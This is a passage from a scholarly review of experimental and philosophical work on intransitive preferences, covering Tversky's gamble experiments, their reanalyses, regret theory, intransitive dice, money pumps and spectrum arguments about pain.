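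MST also has exceptions. In the gambles of Mellers and colleagues, 0.51 is below both 0.59 and 0.72, so no moderate utility model can reproduce those figures exactly. But the figures were converted from ratings, so they are weak evidence against the model. He and Natenzon quote a literature review by the same researchers, which found that choices often satisfy the weak and moderate conditions but frequently violate the strong one.

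### One hesitant customer or many decided ones

The package-tour argument concerns a single person, whereas many experiments combine choices from different people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, shows why that matters, using an experiment on snacks by John Clithero. Participants as a group chose KitKat over M&M's 84 per cent of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58 per cent, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61 per cent. SST would require at least 84 for the last pair. But suppose that nobody in the group ever hesitates, and that their rankings divide as follows:

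| Ranking | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, Fruit Snacks | 58% |
| KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's | 3% |
| Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |

Adding up the shares gives exactly the observed figures. The totals violate SST even though each person has a fixed ranking and satisfies it. Similarly, if half of an agency's customers always want Paris, half always want Rome, and all of them like a discount, their combined choices look just like those of one hesitant customer.

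Differences between people cannot explain every pattern. Suppose a group chooses A over B 90 per cent of the time and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 60 per cent of the time. If everyone had a fixed ranking, at most 10 per cent could rank B above A and at most 10 per cent could rank C above B, so at least 80 per cent would have to rank A above C. Si shows that letting individuals choose at random does not explain the pattern either, so long as each of them satisfies SST. The pattern requires some comparisons to be harder than others.

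Si developed a statistical test based on this idea and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged how similar images were. In both, differences between people explained the failures of SST better than differences in difficulty did. That result weakens a good deal of the pooled evidence. Judging by the numbers alone, a mixture of fixed rankings could produce every row of the table of experiments above. For the rectangles, this would mean that some inmates consistently saw one shape as larger. This explanation is much less plausible for the lotteries of Soltani and colleagues, who had adjusted the options until each student was about evenly divided between them. Of the results here, theirs come closest to direct evidence that one person behaves like the customer in the argument.

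Better evidence is hard to collect because an experimenter who wants one person's choice frequencies has to repeat the same question, and the person may remember the earlier answer, learn, or lose interest. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024), in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*, avoided repetition. They used 32 kinds of option, including travel itineraries, fine art and pizza toppings, with five options of each kind. For each kind, forty people chose from each of the 26 possible menus of two or more options, and no participant saw more than one menu of the same kind. This design makes it reasonable to treat the choices as independent and allows a clean test of SST for a population. But McCausland and colleagues point out that a population can violate weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity even when every member satisfies all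 three.

### SST for options that are equally easy to compare

A defender of SST can accept all this and claim only that SST holds when every pair of options in a set is equally easy to compare. The distance in the moderate utility model is then the same for each pair, so the choice probability depends only on the difference in value, and SST follows. The package tours fall outside this narrower claim because Paris with a dollar and Paris without one are far easier to compare than Paris and Rome. Mellers and Biagini's review supports the restriction, since they argued that whether SST is violated depends on how comparable the options are.

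The restricted claim is reasonable, provided ease of comparison can be measured independently of SST. Otherwise a defender could dismiss any violation by saying that the options were not equally easy to compare. For rectangles, one can measure shape and area. For lotteries, Si describes a method that Enke and Shubatt used in 2023. They asked people which of two lotteries had the higher expected value, a question with a correct answer, and counted the mistakes. If two pairs have the same difference in expected value, the pair with more mistakes is harder to compare. Holidays have no equivalent question with a correct answer, so the restricted claim is difficult to test for them.

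Even where it is testable, the restricted claim is about how reliably people distinguish options of various kinds. It gives the customer no reason to stop hesitating over Rome when Paris becomes a dollar cheaper. Someone might still say that she ought to stop, because if the two cities are worth the same to her, Paris with a dollar off is worth more. Whether someone could exploit her hesitation to make her lose money is a separate question, which belongs with money pumps that need no strict cycle. If the cities are equal in value, though, each choice of Rome over P+ costs her at most one dollar.

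If the two trips are not equally good for her, and she divides her choices evenly only because the comparison is hard, she may lose much more than a dollar whenever she picks the wrong city. Obeying SST would not prevent that, because a customer who let the discount decide would take P+ over Rome every time, as SST requires, even if Rome were the better trip for her.

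## The evidence on whether people's preferences cycle, from 1969

Mr. S. is an invented character, and by the late 1960s nobody had shown that real people choose as he does. Davidson, Marschak and other experimenters had looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity (WST) and found none beyond what chance could explain. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) suspected that they had lacked a theory for choosing which options to offer. He started with a rule of thumb that produces cycles and designed his options around it.

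### Tversky's gambles

Each of his five gambles paid a prize or nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 (0.29) | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 (0.33) | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 (0.38) | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 (0.42) | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 (0.46) | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People could therefore see a 25-cent difference in the prize at once, but could hardly see a difference of 1/24 in the chance of winning.

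Tversky expected some people to choose by the prizes when the chances of winning were close, and by the chances when those were far apart. He called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It is lexicographic because it compares one feature before the other, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second, and a semiorder because it ignores small differences in the first feature.

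Suppose that someone ignores differences of up to 2/24 in the chance of winning and takes the larger prize instead. He chooses a over b, where the chances differ by 1/24, and b over d, where they differ by 2/24. But he chooses d over a, because d's chance is better by 3/24, which is too much to ignore. Of the ten possible sets of three from the five gambles, five give a cycle like this one.

In a first session, Tversky offered 18 Harvard undergraduates the four neighbouring pairs and the extreme pair, a and e, three times each. He kept the eight who mostly took the larger prize in at least three of the neighbouring pairs but mostly took e over a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose from each of the ten pairs 20 times. Tversky mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

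The table shows how often Participant 1 chose the gamble in the row over the gamble in the column:

| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | | | | 85% |

His majority choices match the rule with a threshold of 2/24 in all ten pairs. He usually chose each gamble over the next one down the list, but 85 per cent of the time he chose e over a. Six of the eight participants violated WST, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and Tversky judged the violations statistically significant for five of them.

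In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each student tended to ignore, and used that estimate to set the applicants' scores. Cycles appeared in 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants. The expected rate was 20 per cent if weak stochastic transitivity (WST) held and 30 per cent under the lexicographic semiorder.

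Tversky selected his participants and designed the options to produce cycles. That is a reasonable way to show that stable cycles can occur, but it provides little evidence of how common they are. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. Among 36 other undergraduates, 13 met the selection criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps between the gambles' chances of winning.

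### A person whose ranking changes

Tversky treated a majority of choices as a preference. In *Transitivity of preferences*, the psychologists Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober objected in 2011 that this can create a cycle where none exists. They imagined a professor who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days:

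| Day | Ranking by distance |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

If the student offers each pair of places equally often on each day, she chooses A over B on Mondays and Fridays, B over C on Mondays and Wednesdays, and C over A on Wednesdays and Fridays. So p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) are all 2/3, which violates WST even though her ranking is transitive every day. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern for three voters, whose majority decisions form a cycle although each voter has a consistent ranking.

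A department head who offered this professor a swap each day could get money out of her, but only because her ranking changes between offers. Davidson and colleagues did not count such changes as irrational.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested a different condition, the triangle inequality:

p(x,y) + p(y,z) − p(x,z) ≤ 1.

The triangle inequality follows from assuming that the person has some transitive ranking on each occasion. Whenever she ranks x above y and y above z, she must also rank x above z. She ranks them that way on at least p(x,y) + p(y,z) − 1 of occasions, so p(x,z) must be at least that. The professor just satisfies the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses x over y and y over z 90 per cent of the time, and x over z 70 per cent of the time, satisfies WST but violates the triangle inequality, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. With up to five options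 and no ties, choice frequencies satisfy all the triangle inequalities exactly when some mixture of rankings could have produced them.

Six of Tversky's eight participants violated at least one of these inequalities, but the violations were statistically significant only for Participant 3. He chose a over d 60 per cent of the time and d over e every time, so he should have chosen a over e at least 60 per cent of the time, but he did so only 25 per cent of the time. Participant 1 violated six inequalities, but by 0.15 at most, and each of his frequencies came from only 20 choices. Deviations at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.34).

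In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne pointed out that Tversky's original test also used the wrong statistical distribution, because the standard one does not apply to hypotheses made up of inequalities, such as WST. When they corrected for this, only one of his participants violated WST significantly. Few people noticed the correction. Regenwetter and colleagues counted fewer than 25 citations of it over twenty years, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's paper.

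They also repeated the experiment with 18 University of Illinois students they had not preselected. The students chose 20 times from each pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's own, with the prizes adjusted to 2007 dollars; a set in which every gamble had an expected value of $8.80; and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only two of the resulting 54 sets of choices violated the triangle inequalities significantly, about as many as would occur by chance, and both came from the same student.

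Those results fit the view that people's rankings are transitive but vary. They do not establish it, because someone whose preferences cycle can also satisfy the triangle inequality if he makes enough mistakes. Suppose he prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, and picks the wrong option in each pair with probability m. The left side of the inequality is then (1 − m) + (1 − m) − m, or 2 − 3m, which is at most 1 when m is at least one third. That error rate is extreme, but many of the observed frequencies are not far from one half.

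### Separating mistakes from preferences

Mistakes can also have the opposite effect. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, give the example of a person who always prefers x to y, y to z and x to z. She errs 5 per cent of the time on each of the first two pairs and 25 per cent of the time on the last. Her frequencies are therefore 0.95, 0.95 and 0.75. Since 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, which is more than 1, she violates the triangle inequality even though her ranking is transitive and never changes.

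The psychologist Michael Birnbaum tries to estimate how often people make mistakes directly, using what he calls true-and-error models. He assumes that a person's real preferences, which may be cyclic, stay the same within a session but can change between sessions, and that each pair of options has its own error rate. If the experimenter asks the same question twice in one session and gets different answers, one must be a mistake. With an error rate of m, the two answers differ with probability 2m(1 − m), so if people contradict themselves 18 per cent of the time, the error rate is 10 per cent.

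Repeating the choices also makes a real cycle easier to recognise. With an error rate of 10 per cent, someone with the ranking A, B, C will choose A over B, B over C and C over A about 8 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1), but will give that pattern twice in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. Someone who really has the cycle will give it twice in a row about 53 per cent of the time. Birnbaum and his co-authors have generally found that few people repeat an intransitive pattern.

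In 2018 Butler and Pogrebna looked for cycles using gambles arranged in a circle, each more likely than not to pay more than the next. People who pick the gamble more likely to pay more will choose in a cycle, and some philosophers and economists defend picking this way as reasonable. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Butler and Pogrebna found evidence of intransitive preferences using both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. In 2020 Birnbaum reanalysed their results and argued that changing preferences combined with mistakes could explain the patterns.

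Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether cycles come mainly from mistakes by looking at how long people take to choose. People usually take longer, and make more mistakes, when two options are close in value. If the cycles came mainly from mistakes, at least one choice in each cycle should tend to be slow. In an experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues, 30 people chose 20 times from each pair of five gambles. In 90 per cent of the cycles in their majority choices, every choice was faster than the person's own median.

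Their formal test compares whole distributions of response times. It counts x as preferred to y if, for every time limit, the person chooses x within the limit at least as often as y, and more often for at least one limit. Fast choices of x and slow choices of y suggest that the choices of y were mistakes. The test requires no assumption about the distribution of the errors except that they average zero.

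One participant in the scanner experiment chose in a cycle with frequencies of 55, 80 and 60 per cent, but the times did not confirm the last preference, so the test was inconclusive. Another chose in a cycle with frequencies of 65, 90 and 60 per cent, and the times confirmed all three preferences, so the test counted the cycle as real.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the test to this experiment and to one by Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro, in which 60 people each made 960 choices. The test could identify all the preferences in only 54 per cent of closed chains of options in the scanner experiment and 21 per cent in the other. Of those chains, 9 per cent were intransitive for the median person in the scanner experiment and 20 per cent in the other.

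They conclude that no model with transitive preferences can explain these cases, even if the preferences change from one occasion to the next. This conclusion depends on response times reflecting how much better one option is than another. Suppose the professor who ranks meeting places by distance takes equally long over every choice. The test then counts whichever option she chooses more often as the preferred one. She chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, so the test finds a cycle even though her ranking is transitive every day.

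Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can reply that if A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C is the largest, so she should make that choice fastest. This is plausible for gambles, where the differences come in degrees, but less so for someone who remembers an order and answers from memory.

### Tversky's data refitted

In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues compared explanations of the choices instead of testing for one kind of violation. They used Tversky's data and data from four later experiments with the same gambles, including the Illinois and scanner experiments.

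Their main model develops an idea that Tversky proposed alongside the lexicographic semiorder. A person weighs one gamble's advantage in prize against the other's advantage in chance of winning, and neither advantage has to grow in proportion to the difference in prize or chance. For gambles d steps apart in the list, the model gives the balance in favour of the larger prize as s = a₀ + a₁d, and the probability of choosing the larger prize as eˢ/(1 + eˢ). If s is positive for neighbours and negative for gambles further apart, the person's preferences cycle.

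For Participant 1 the best-fitting values are a₀ = 2.52 and a₁ = −0.98:

| Steps apart | s | Predicted choice of larger prize | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 | 82% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | −0.42 | 40% | 43% |
| 4 | −1.40 | 20% | 15% |

Two numbers thus reproduce ten frequencies quite closely. Ranyard and colleagues also tried a version of the lexicographic semiorder, in which s jumps from one value to another at a threshold. The gradual model fitted better for most people whose choices cycled, so these people were probably weighing both features rather than ignoring one.

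The five experiments had 116 participants, but choices survive for only 90, because Tversky and another experimenter did not follow up the people they screened out. For 41 people, Ranyard and colleagues found strong support for a model that violates WST. That is 35 per cent of all participants, or 46 per cent of those with data. Participants' other choices, made in a pretest or another part of the experiment, predicted the cycles fairly well. Of the 29 people predicted to violate WST from those choices, 20 did so by this measure, compared with five of the 31 who were not predicted to.

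Some of the 41 are stronger evidence against transitivity than others. For 15 of them, the best-fitting version of the model violates WST but satisfies the triangle inequalities, so a changing transitive ranking could produce the same frequencies. For the other 26, it violates both. In the Illinois experiment, where Regenwetter and colleagues had found almost no evidence against transitivity, Ranyard and colleagues found strong support for a violation of WST in four of the 18 students.

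The two groups reach different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. Regenwetter and colleagues asked whether chance could explain a person's departures from the triangle inequalities, and found that it could for Participant 1. Ranyard and colleagues compared how probable his choices are under different models. They calculated that the choices are roughly 14,000 times more probable under the gradual model than under one that allows any frequencies satisfying the triangle inequalities. A test's failure to reject changing rankings is therefore weak evidence for them.

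The figure of 14,000 partly reflects how little the model of changing rankings rules out. The model allows almost any mixture of the 120 possible orders of five gambles, so it gives each possible result a low probability and does worse than any more specific model that fits. A more specific account of how rankings change might do better, but nobody in this dispute has proposed one that predicts, as Tversky's rule does, that people will mostly choose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance between distant ones.

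On balance, some people's choices between these gambles seem to reflect cyclic preferences. The figures of 35 and 46 per cent are not estimates of how many people have such preferences in everyday life, where options are rarely spaced to produce them.

### Cyclic choices and rationality

People's choices can cycle reliably even when their strict preferences do not. Tversky and most later experimenters did not let participants say that they had no preference. Someone who is indifferent between a and b, or cannot rank them, must still pick one, and may pick a because it has the larger prize. If he picks b over d for the same reason but strictly prefers d to a, his choices form a cycle although he has only one strict preference. He would not pay to exchange b for a, so the department head's scheme would fail. An experimenter would have had to ask these participants to pay to find out whether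 they could be pumped.

Tversky accepted the money-pump argument and called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but he doubted that his participants were irrational. Weighing every feature of every option takes effort, and a rule that ignores small differences usually gives a good answer. Most situations, unlike his experiment, are not designed to exploit the rule. Even in the experiment, someone who follows the rule with a threshold of 2/24 never gives up more than 23 cents of expected value in a single choice.

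This is a good defence of using the rule, though not of the resulting cycle. A person can reasonably rely on a method that sometimes goes wrong and still want to correct the result when somebody points it out. Most of the participants seemed to see it that way. Tversky reports that the great majority said preferences should be transitive and were confident that theirs had been. In the second experiment, some asked to see the record. One of them said he must have made a mistake when he saw his own cycles, but when he heard the rule explained he called it a reasonable way to choose. Tversky also cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon, who found that people confronted with their own intransitive choices tended to change them to make them transitive.

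In 1990, Chu and Chu tested the effect of real losses on preference reversal, a pattern in which a person chooses a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a large one, but puts a higher price on the long shot. Suppose he prices the long shot at $6 and the safer bet at $5. A trader can sell him the long shot for $6, exchange it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buy that back for $5. He then has neither bet and is a dollar poorer. Chu and Chu put participants through a money pump, and those participants soon changed their choices.

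So people do not generally accept such losses to keep their preferences, and a trader could not expect to keep collecting money from them for long. The person in this example can stop the losses by lowering his price for the long shot, by choosing it over the safer bet, or by refusing to trade, but he cannot learn from the losses which of his attitudes was mistaken. If he merely refuses to trade, he may still have the same preferences.

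## Arguments that some cyclic preferences are rational, from 1982

Most of Tversky's participants thought their preferences should be transitive. Since 1982, several economists and philosophers have described people who would keep their cyclic preferences, because each preference comes from something they care about on reflection, such as avoiding regret or winning a contest.

### Regret

Someone who picks one gamble and then learns that another would have paid more may feel worse than the lost money alone explains. In 1982, the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden based regret theory on this feeling. Bell (1982) explored a similar idea in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*. He suggested that expected utility theory appears to fail because money does not fully describe what a person gets.

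Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, states regret theory compactly. Let Φ(x,y) be the advantage of receiving x when the rejected gamble would have paid y. It rises with x, and Φ(y,x) = −Φ(x,y). To compare two gambles, a person works out Φ for each state of the world, multiplies it by the probability of that state, and adds up the results. She prefers the first gamble if the total is positive. If Φ(x,y) is u(x) − u(y), this is expected utility theory and her preferences are transitive. Regret theory adds that large differences count disproportionately, so when x > y > z, Φ(x,z) is greater than Φ(x,y) + Φ(y,z).

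Cubing each difference satisfies these conditions. Suppose that three gambles depend on the same three equally likely states, with payoffs in hundreds of dollars:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A is ahead of B by 1 in two states and behind by 2 in the other. Since 1 + 1 − 8 = −6, she prefers B to A. B is also ahead of C by 1 in two states and behind by 2 in the other, which again gives −6, so she prefers C to B. But A is ahead of C by 2 in one state and behind by 1 in the other two. That gives 8 − 1 − 1 = 6, so she prefers A to C, and her preferences form a cycle.

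Each of these gambles offers equal chances of $100, $200 and $300, so they are the same gamble under a theory based only on the chances of each payoff. But she cares how the payoffs compare in each state. If she holds A and state 3 occurs, she gets $100 and knows that B would have paid $300.

Adding $30 to A in every state raises its leads over B to 1.3 and cuts its shortfall to 1.7, but 2.197 + 2.197 − 4.913 is still slightly below zero, so she still prefers B. Yet the improved A gives her equal chances of $330, $230 and $130, while B gives her equal chances of $300, $200 and $100. The improved A stochastically dominates B, which means that for any sum, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more, and for some sums it is more likely. She switches to A only when the addition reaches about $33. *Similarity Judgments in Choice under Uncertainty* (1998) lists the "rational" violation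 of stochastic dominance among the theory's unique and controversial predictions. The theory does not let her choose a gamble that pays less in every state, because Φ would then be negative in every state.

Giving up $30 on average is reasonable if she really would suffer in state 3 from getting $170 less than B would have paid, just as it is reasonable to pay for a more comfortable seat. Someone who didn't expect to feel this way would have no comparable reason to cube the differences.

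Preferences can also keep a good deal of structure without transitivity. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, derived a form of regret theory from axioms close to those Savage used to derive expected utility theory. He dropped transitivity and strengthened some of the other axioms. For choices among more than two acts, he let the preference between any two depend on which other acts are available.

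That dependence matters when all three gambles are on offer. Suppose she scores each gamble by adding up its comparisons with the two she would reject. A then scores −6 against B and +6 against C, for a total of 0, and B and C also total 0. She is indifferent among the three and can take any of them, so the objection that Mr. S. cannot make a rational choice among his jobs doesn't apply to her.

It also affects whether a trader can pump her. Say she holds A and pays to exchange it for B. When the trader offers C, she may still think about A. She then compares keeping B, having rejected A and C, with taking C, having rejected A and B. Both score 0, so she has no reason to pay a second fee. But if she forgets each gamble as soon as she trades it away, every offer is a choice between only two gambles, and she pays for all three swaps. Humphrey mentions the view that an agent whose violations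 of transitivity are rational under regret theory would recognise an attempt at a money pump and avoid it. That requires foresight, whereas in this example she only has to remember the gambles she gave up.

Peter Fishburn proposed a related theory, also in 1982. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* describes its function φ(p,q), which compares whole lotteries and satisfies φ(q,p) = −φ(p,q). The function is linear in each lottery, so if p is an even chance of two other lotteries, φ(p,q) is the average of their scores against q. The theory defines a lottery only by its payoffs and their chances, so the three gambles in the table count as one lottery. That lottery's score against itself must equal its own negative, so the score is 0. Fishburn's theory therefore allows cycles only among lotteries that offer different chances.

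### Choosing the likelier winner

One function of Fishburn's kind is the chance that p pays more than q, minus the chance that q pays more than p. A person who follows it picks whichever lottery is more likely to come out ahead. Take three independent lotteries, each with three equally likely payoffs:

| Lottery | Payoffs | Wins against the next lottery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 2 and 4 beat B's 1; 9 beats all three |
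| B | 1, 6, 8 | 6 beats C's 3 and 5; 8 beats all three |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 3 beats A's 2; 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4 |

Each comparison has nine equally likely pairings. A beats B in five of them, B beats C in five, and C beats A in five, although all three lotteries pay 5 on average.

The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła discovered this possibility in 1959 and applied it to steel bars. Given three batches, a bar from the first may usually be stronger than one from the second, one from the second usually stronger than one from the third, and one from the third usually stronger than one from the first. *Intransitive Dice* (Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues, 2013) notes that Steinhaus and Trybuła's short paper did not mention dice, which later made the paradox famous. The best-known set is Bradley Efron's four dice, each of which beats the next in a cycle with probability 2/3.

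Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, report that the smallest of the three winning chances can be as high as (√5 − 1)/2, or 61.8 per cent, for options with "three equiprobable attributes". That cannot be right for independent lotteries like those above, because each comparison has nine equally likely pairings, so every winning chance is a whole number of ninths. According to *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio and the Area Under the Receiver Operating* (2023), 61.8 per cent is the upper bound for every loop of three independent random quantities, whatever their payoffs and probabilities. Six ninths (66.7 per cent) is above that bound, so the smallest winning chance in a loop of these lotteries can be at most five ninths (55.6 per cent).

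Three independent gambles with unequal probabilities can form a cycle in which each is more likely than not to beat the next. Suppose A always pays 3, B pays 2 with probability g and otherwise 5, and C pays 4 with probability g and otherwise 1. A beats B with probability g, and C beats A with probability g. B beats C whenever B pays 5, and also when B pays 2 and C pays 1, so the probability that B beats C is (1 − g) + g(1 − g), or 1 − g². In a version due to the statistician Colin Blyth, g is 0.6, so A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.64, and C beats A with probability 0.6. The three probabilities are equal when g = 1 − g², which makes each about 0.618.

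Longer loops allow higher winning chances. Efron's dice reach the maximum for a loop of four, and *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020) gives 3/4 as the limit for very long loops. The bound does not apply to gambles that depend on the same event. In the regret example, A pays more than B in two of the three states, B pays more than C in two, and C pays more than A in two. Choosing the likelier winner from each pair produces a cycle with winning chances of 2/3, which runs in the opposite direction to the cycle that regret produces.

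Butler and Pogrebna credit this defence of cyclic choices to Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy. A fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio earns the most over the year. Portfolio A yields $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million. B yields $3 million for certain. C yields $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. A broker who trusts transitivity will therefore pick A over C without comparing them, but C beats A with probability 5/9. Relying on transitivity lowers her chance of the reward by 1/9. Butler and Pogrebna add that firms do use incentives of this kind, and that theories with a transitivity axiom include no warning about them.

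The example works because the broker doesn't keep what the portfolio earns. She wants the reward, and her preference for a 5/9 chance of it over a 4/9 chance is transitive. She would be wrong to assume that a portfolio has the same chance of winning against every other portfolio.

The rule is hard to defend for someone who does keep the earnings. Suppose one gamble pays $101, $101 and $100 in three equally likely states, and another pays $100, $100 and $1,100. The rule picks the first because it pays more in two of the three states, but it pays only a dollar more in each, and about $333 less on average. The statistician John Pratt made the general objection in 1972 that if a plausible rule for choosing conflicts with transitivity, the conflict may count against the rule. Butler and Pogrebna accept that very few people may want only to come out ahead, but hold that requiring transitivity of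 everyone will sometimes lead to a worse choice.

### Races, pies and majorities

Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, use Blyth's example of three runners to show why the money pump can fail. Suppose runner A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.60, and C beats A with probability 0.65. A gambler who wants to win his bet backs A against B, B against C, and C against A.

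He has bet on A in a race against B, and a trader offers to move his bet to C for a small fee, arguing that C usually beats A. He refuses, because C isn't running. The trader could instead offer to replace B with C in the race and let him back C. That raises his chance of winning from 0.55 to 0.65, so he pays. He won't pay for any further change, because no other race gives him a better chance. He ranks the three races transitively by the favourite's chance of winning, even though his choices of runner form a cycle.

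Bar-Hillel and Margalit call such choices "inherently comparative", because what a person gets from an option depends on which option she rejected. The runners still face one risk, since whoever schedules the races can favour one of them. Bar-Hillel and Margalit also count choices driven by regret as inherently comparative, and hold that nobody can money-pump a person whose cycles come from regret either. As the exchange of gambles showed, that is true only if she keeps comparing what she holds with everything she has given up.

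Blyth also applied the likelier-winner rule to pies, whose taste varies from day to day. A diner might choose apple over blueberry, blueberry over cherry and cherry over apple, each time because the first is more likely to give him the greater satisfaction. The rule gives odd results even without a cycle. Suppose the pies rank as follows:

| Share of days | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
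| 25% | Apple | Blueberry | Cherry |
| 35% | Blueberry | Apple | Cherry |
| 40% | Cherry | Apple | Blueberry |

Apple is better than cherry on 60 per cent of days, so the diner orders apple when those are the only two options. When the waiter says there is also blueberry, the diner switches to cherry, because it is the best of the three on more days than either of the others.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit agree with Blyth, against Pratt, that people may pursue whatever aim they like, but they doubt that anyone aims simply to eat the best pie available. Most people would rather eat a delicious pie that is second best than a horrible one that is better than the others. The race example is more convincing because a bet on the winner pays the same however slow the race was.

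Bar-Hillel and Margalit treat a further group of cycles differently. Someone choosing a house might judge it on twelve equally important features and prefer any house that is better than its rival on eleven of them. Suppose there are twelve houses, and their order on each feature is the order on the previous feature moved round by one place. Each house then beats the next on eleven features, and the twelfth beats the first on eleven, so the preferences form a cycle. The buyer could have valued each house separately, and the rule only saved effort. Bar-Hillel and Margalit defend such rules as approximations, because the effort they save may outweigh the occasional cycle. They don't claim that people who use these rules are safe from a money pump.

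They end by suggesting that perhaps only choices cycle, never preferences. The gambler always prefers the better chance, and the house-buyer's rule may hide a transitive preference. They admit that this would be hard to prove, because they can learn what people prefer only from what people choose.

The economist Paul Anand went further in 1993 and argued that rationality does not require transitivity at all. In his view, neither the meaning of preference nor the money-pump argument shows that it does. If a person's preference between two options depends on which two are on offer, his choices can form a cycle without contradiction, because he makes each one in a different situation. A defender of transitivity therefore has to explain why the situation should not matter.

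### The self-torturer

In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a cycle that does not depend on competition or regret. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one and receive $10,000. He can never turn it down.

The steps are so small that he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. He prefers 1 to 0 because it gives him $10,000 for no discomfort he can notice, and he prefers 2 to 1 for the same reason, and so on to 1,000. But at the top settings he is in such pain that he would gladly return his whole fortune, by then $10 million, to be back at 0. Another $10,000 matters less to him as he gets richer, but he still prefers each next setting because it adds no discomfort he can notice.

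Quinn thought these preferences were natural and did not blame the man for having them. As a remedy, he proposed choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it.

One reply is that the steps only seem harmless. Suppose the man can tell two settings apart when they differ by at least 20. He can then tell setting 20 from setting 0, but not from setting 1. So settings 0 and 1 compare differently with setting 20, even though he can't tell them apart directly. Once he knows this, he has some reason to doubt that moving from 0 to 1 is harmless.

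He might answer that each step does him some harm, but always less than $10,000 worth. If the harms add up, that is impossible, because a thousand steps that each do less than $10,000 worth of harm cannot together do more than $10 million worth. Davidson and colleagues had reasoned in the same way about a row of options whose neighbours seem equal in value. But adding up the harms assumes that each setting has a fixed value of its own, which a defender of the man's preferences denies. The comparison with a third setting does not rely on this assumption. It makes his indifference to each increase in pain less reasonable, but it does not show which increase he should refuse.

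### Spectrum arguments

The philosophers Larry Temkin, from 1996, and Stuart Rachels, from 1998, built chains whose steps anyone can notice. Their arguments are about which outcomes are better, and so about what a person has reason to prefer. A typical version has four claims, which cannot all be true:

1. A pain is less bad than a slightly milder pain that lasts much longer.
2. A series of such small reductions leads from torture to a mild ache.
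3. A year of torture is worse than a mild ache of any duration.
4. "Worse than" is transitive.

Suppose a series of pains begins with a year of torture at intensity 100, and each step cuts the intensity by 10 per cent and doubles the duration. After 44 steps, the pain is a mild ache, with an intensity just below 1, that lasts about 17.6 trillion years. By the first claim, each pain is worse than the one before. If "worse than" is transitive, the ache is worse than the torture, which the third claim denies. Rachels rejected transitivity. Temkin argued that giving it up deserves serious consideration because giving up any of the other claims also has serious drawbacks.

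Temkin explains this by arguing that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration counts heavily when we compare two pains of similar intensity, but hardly at all when we compare torture with a mild ache. "Better than" would have to be transitive if an outcome's value depended only on its own features, but Temkin thinks the value can depend on what the outcome is compared with. Bar-Hillel and Margalit make a similar point about races, though Temkin's comparisons don't involve an arranged contest.

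Those who keep transitivity must give up something else. They could say that the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by its duration. The ache would then be about 170 billion times as bad as the torture and the third claim would be false, which few people find easy to accept.

Another is to reject the first claim by putting a limit on how much duration can add. Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity multiplied by T/(T + 1), where T is its duration in years:

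| Intensity | Years | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50.0 |
| 90 | 2 | 60.0 |
| 81 | 4 | 64.8 |
| 72.9 | 8 | 64.8 |
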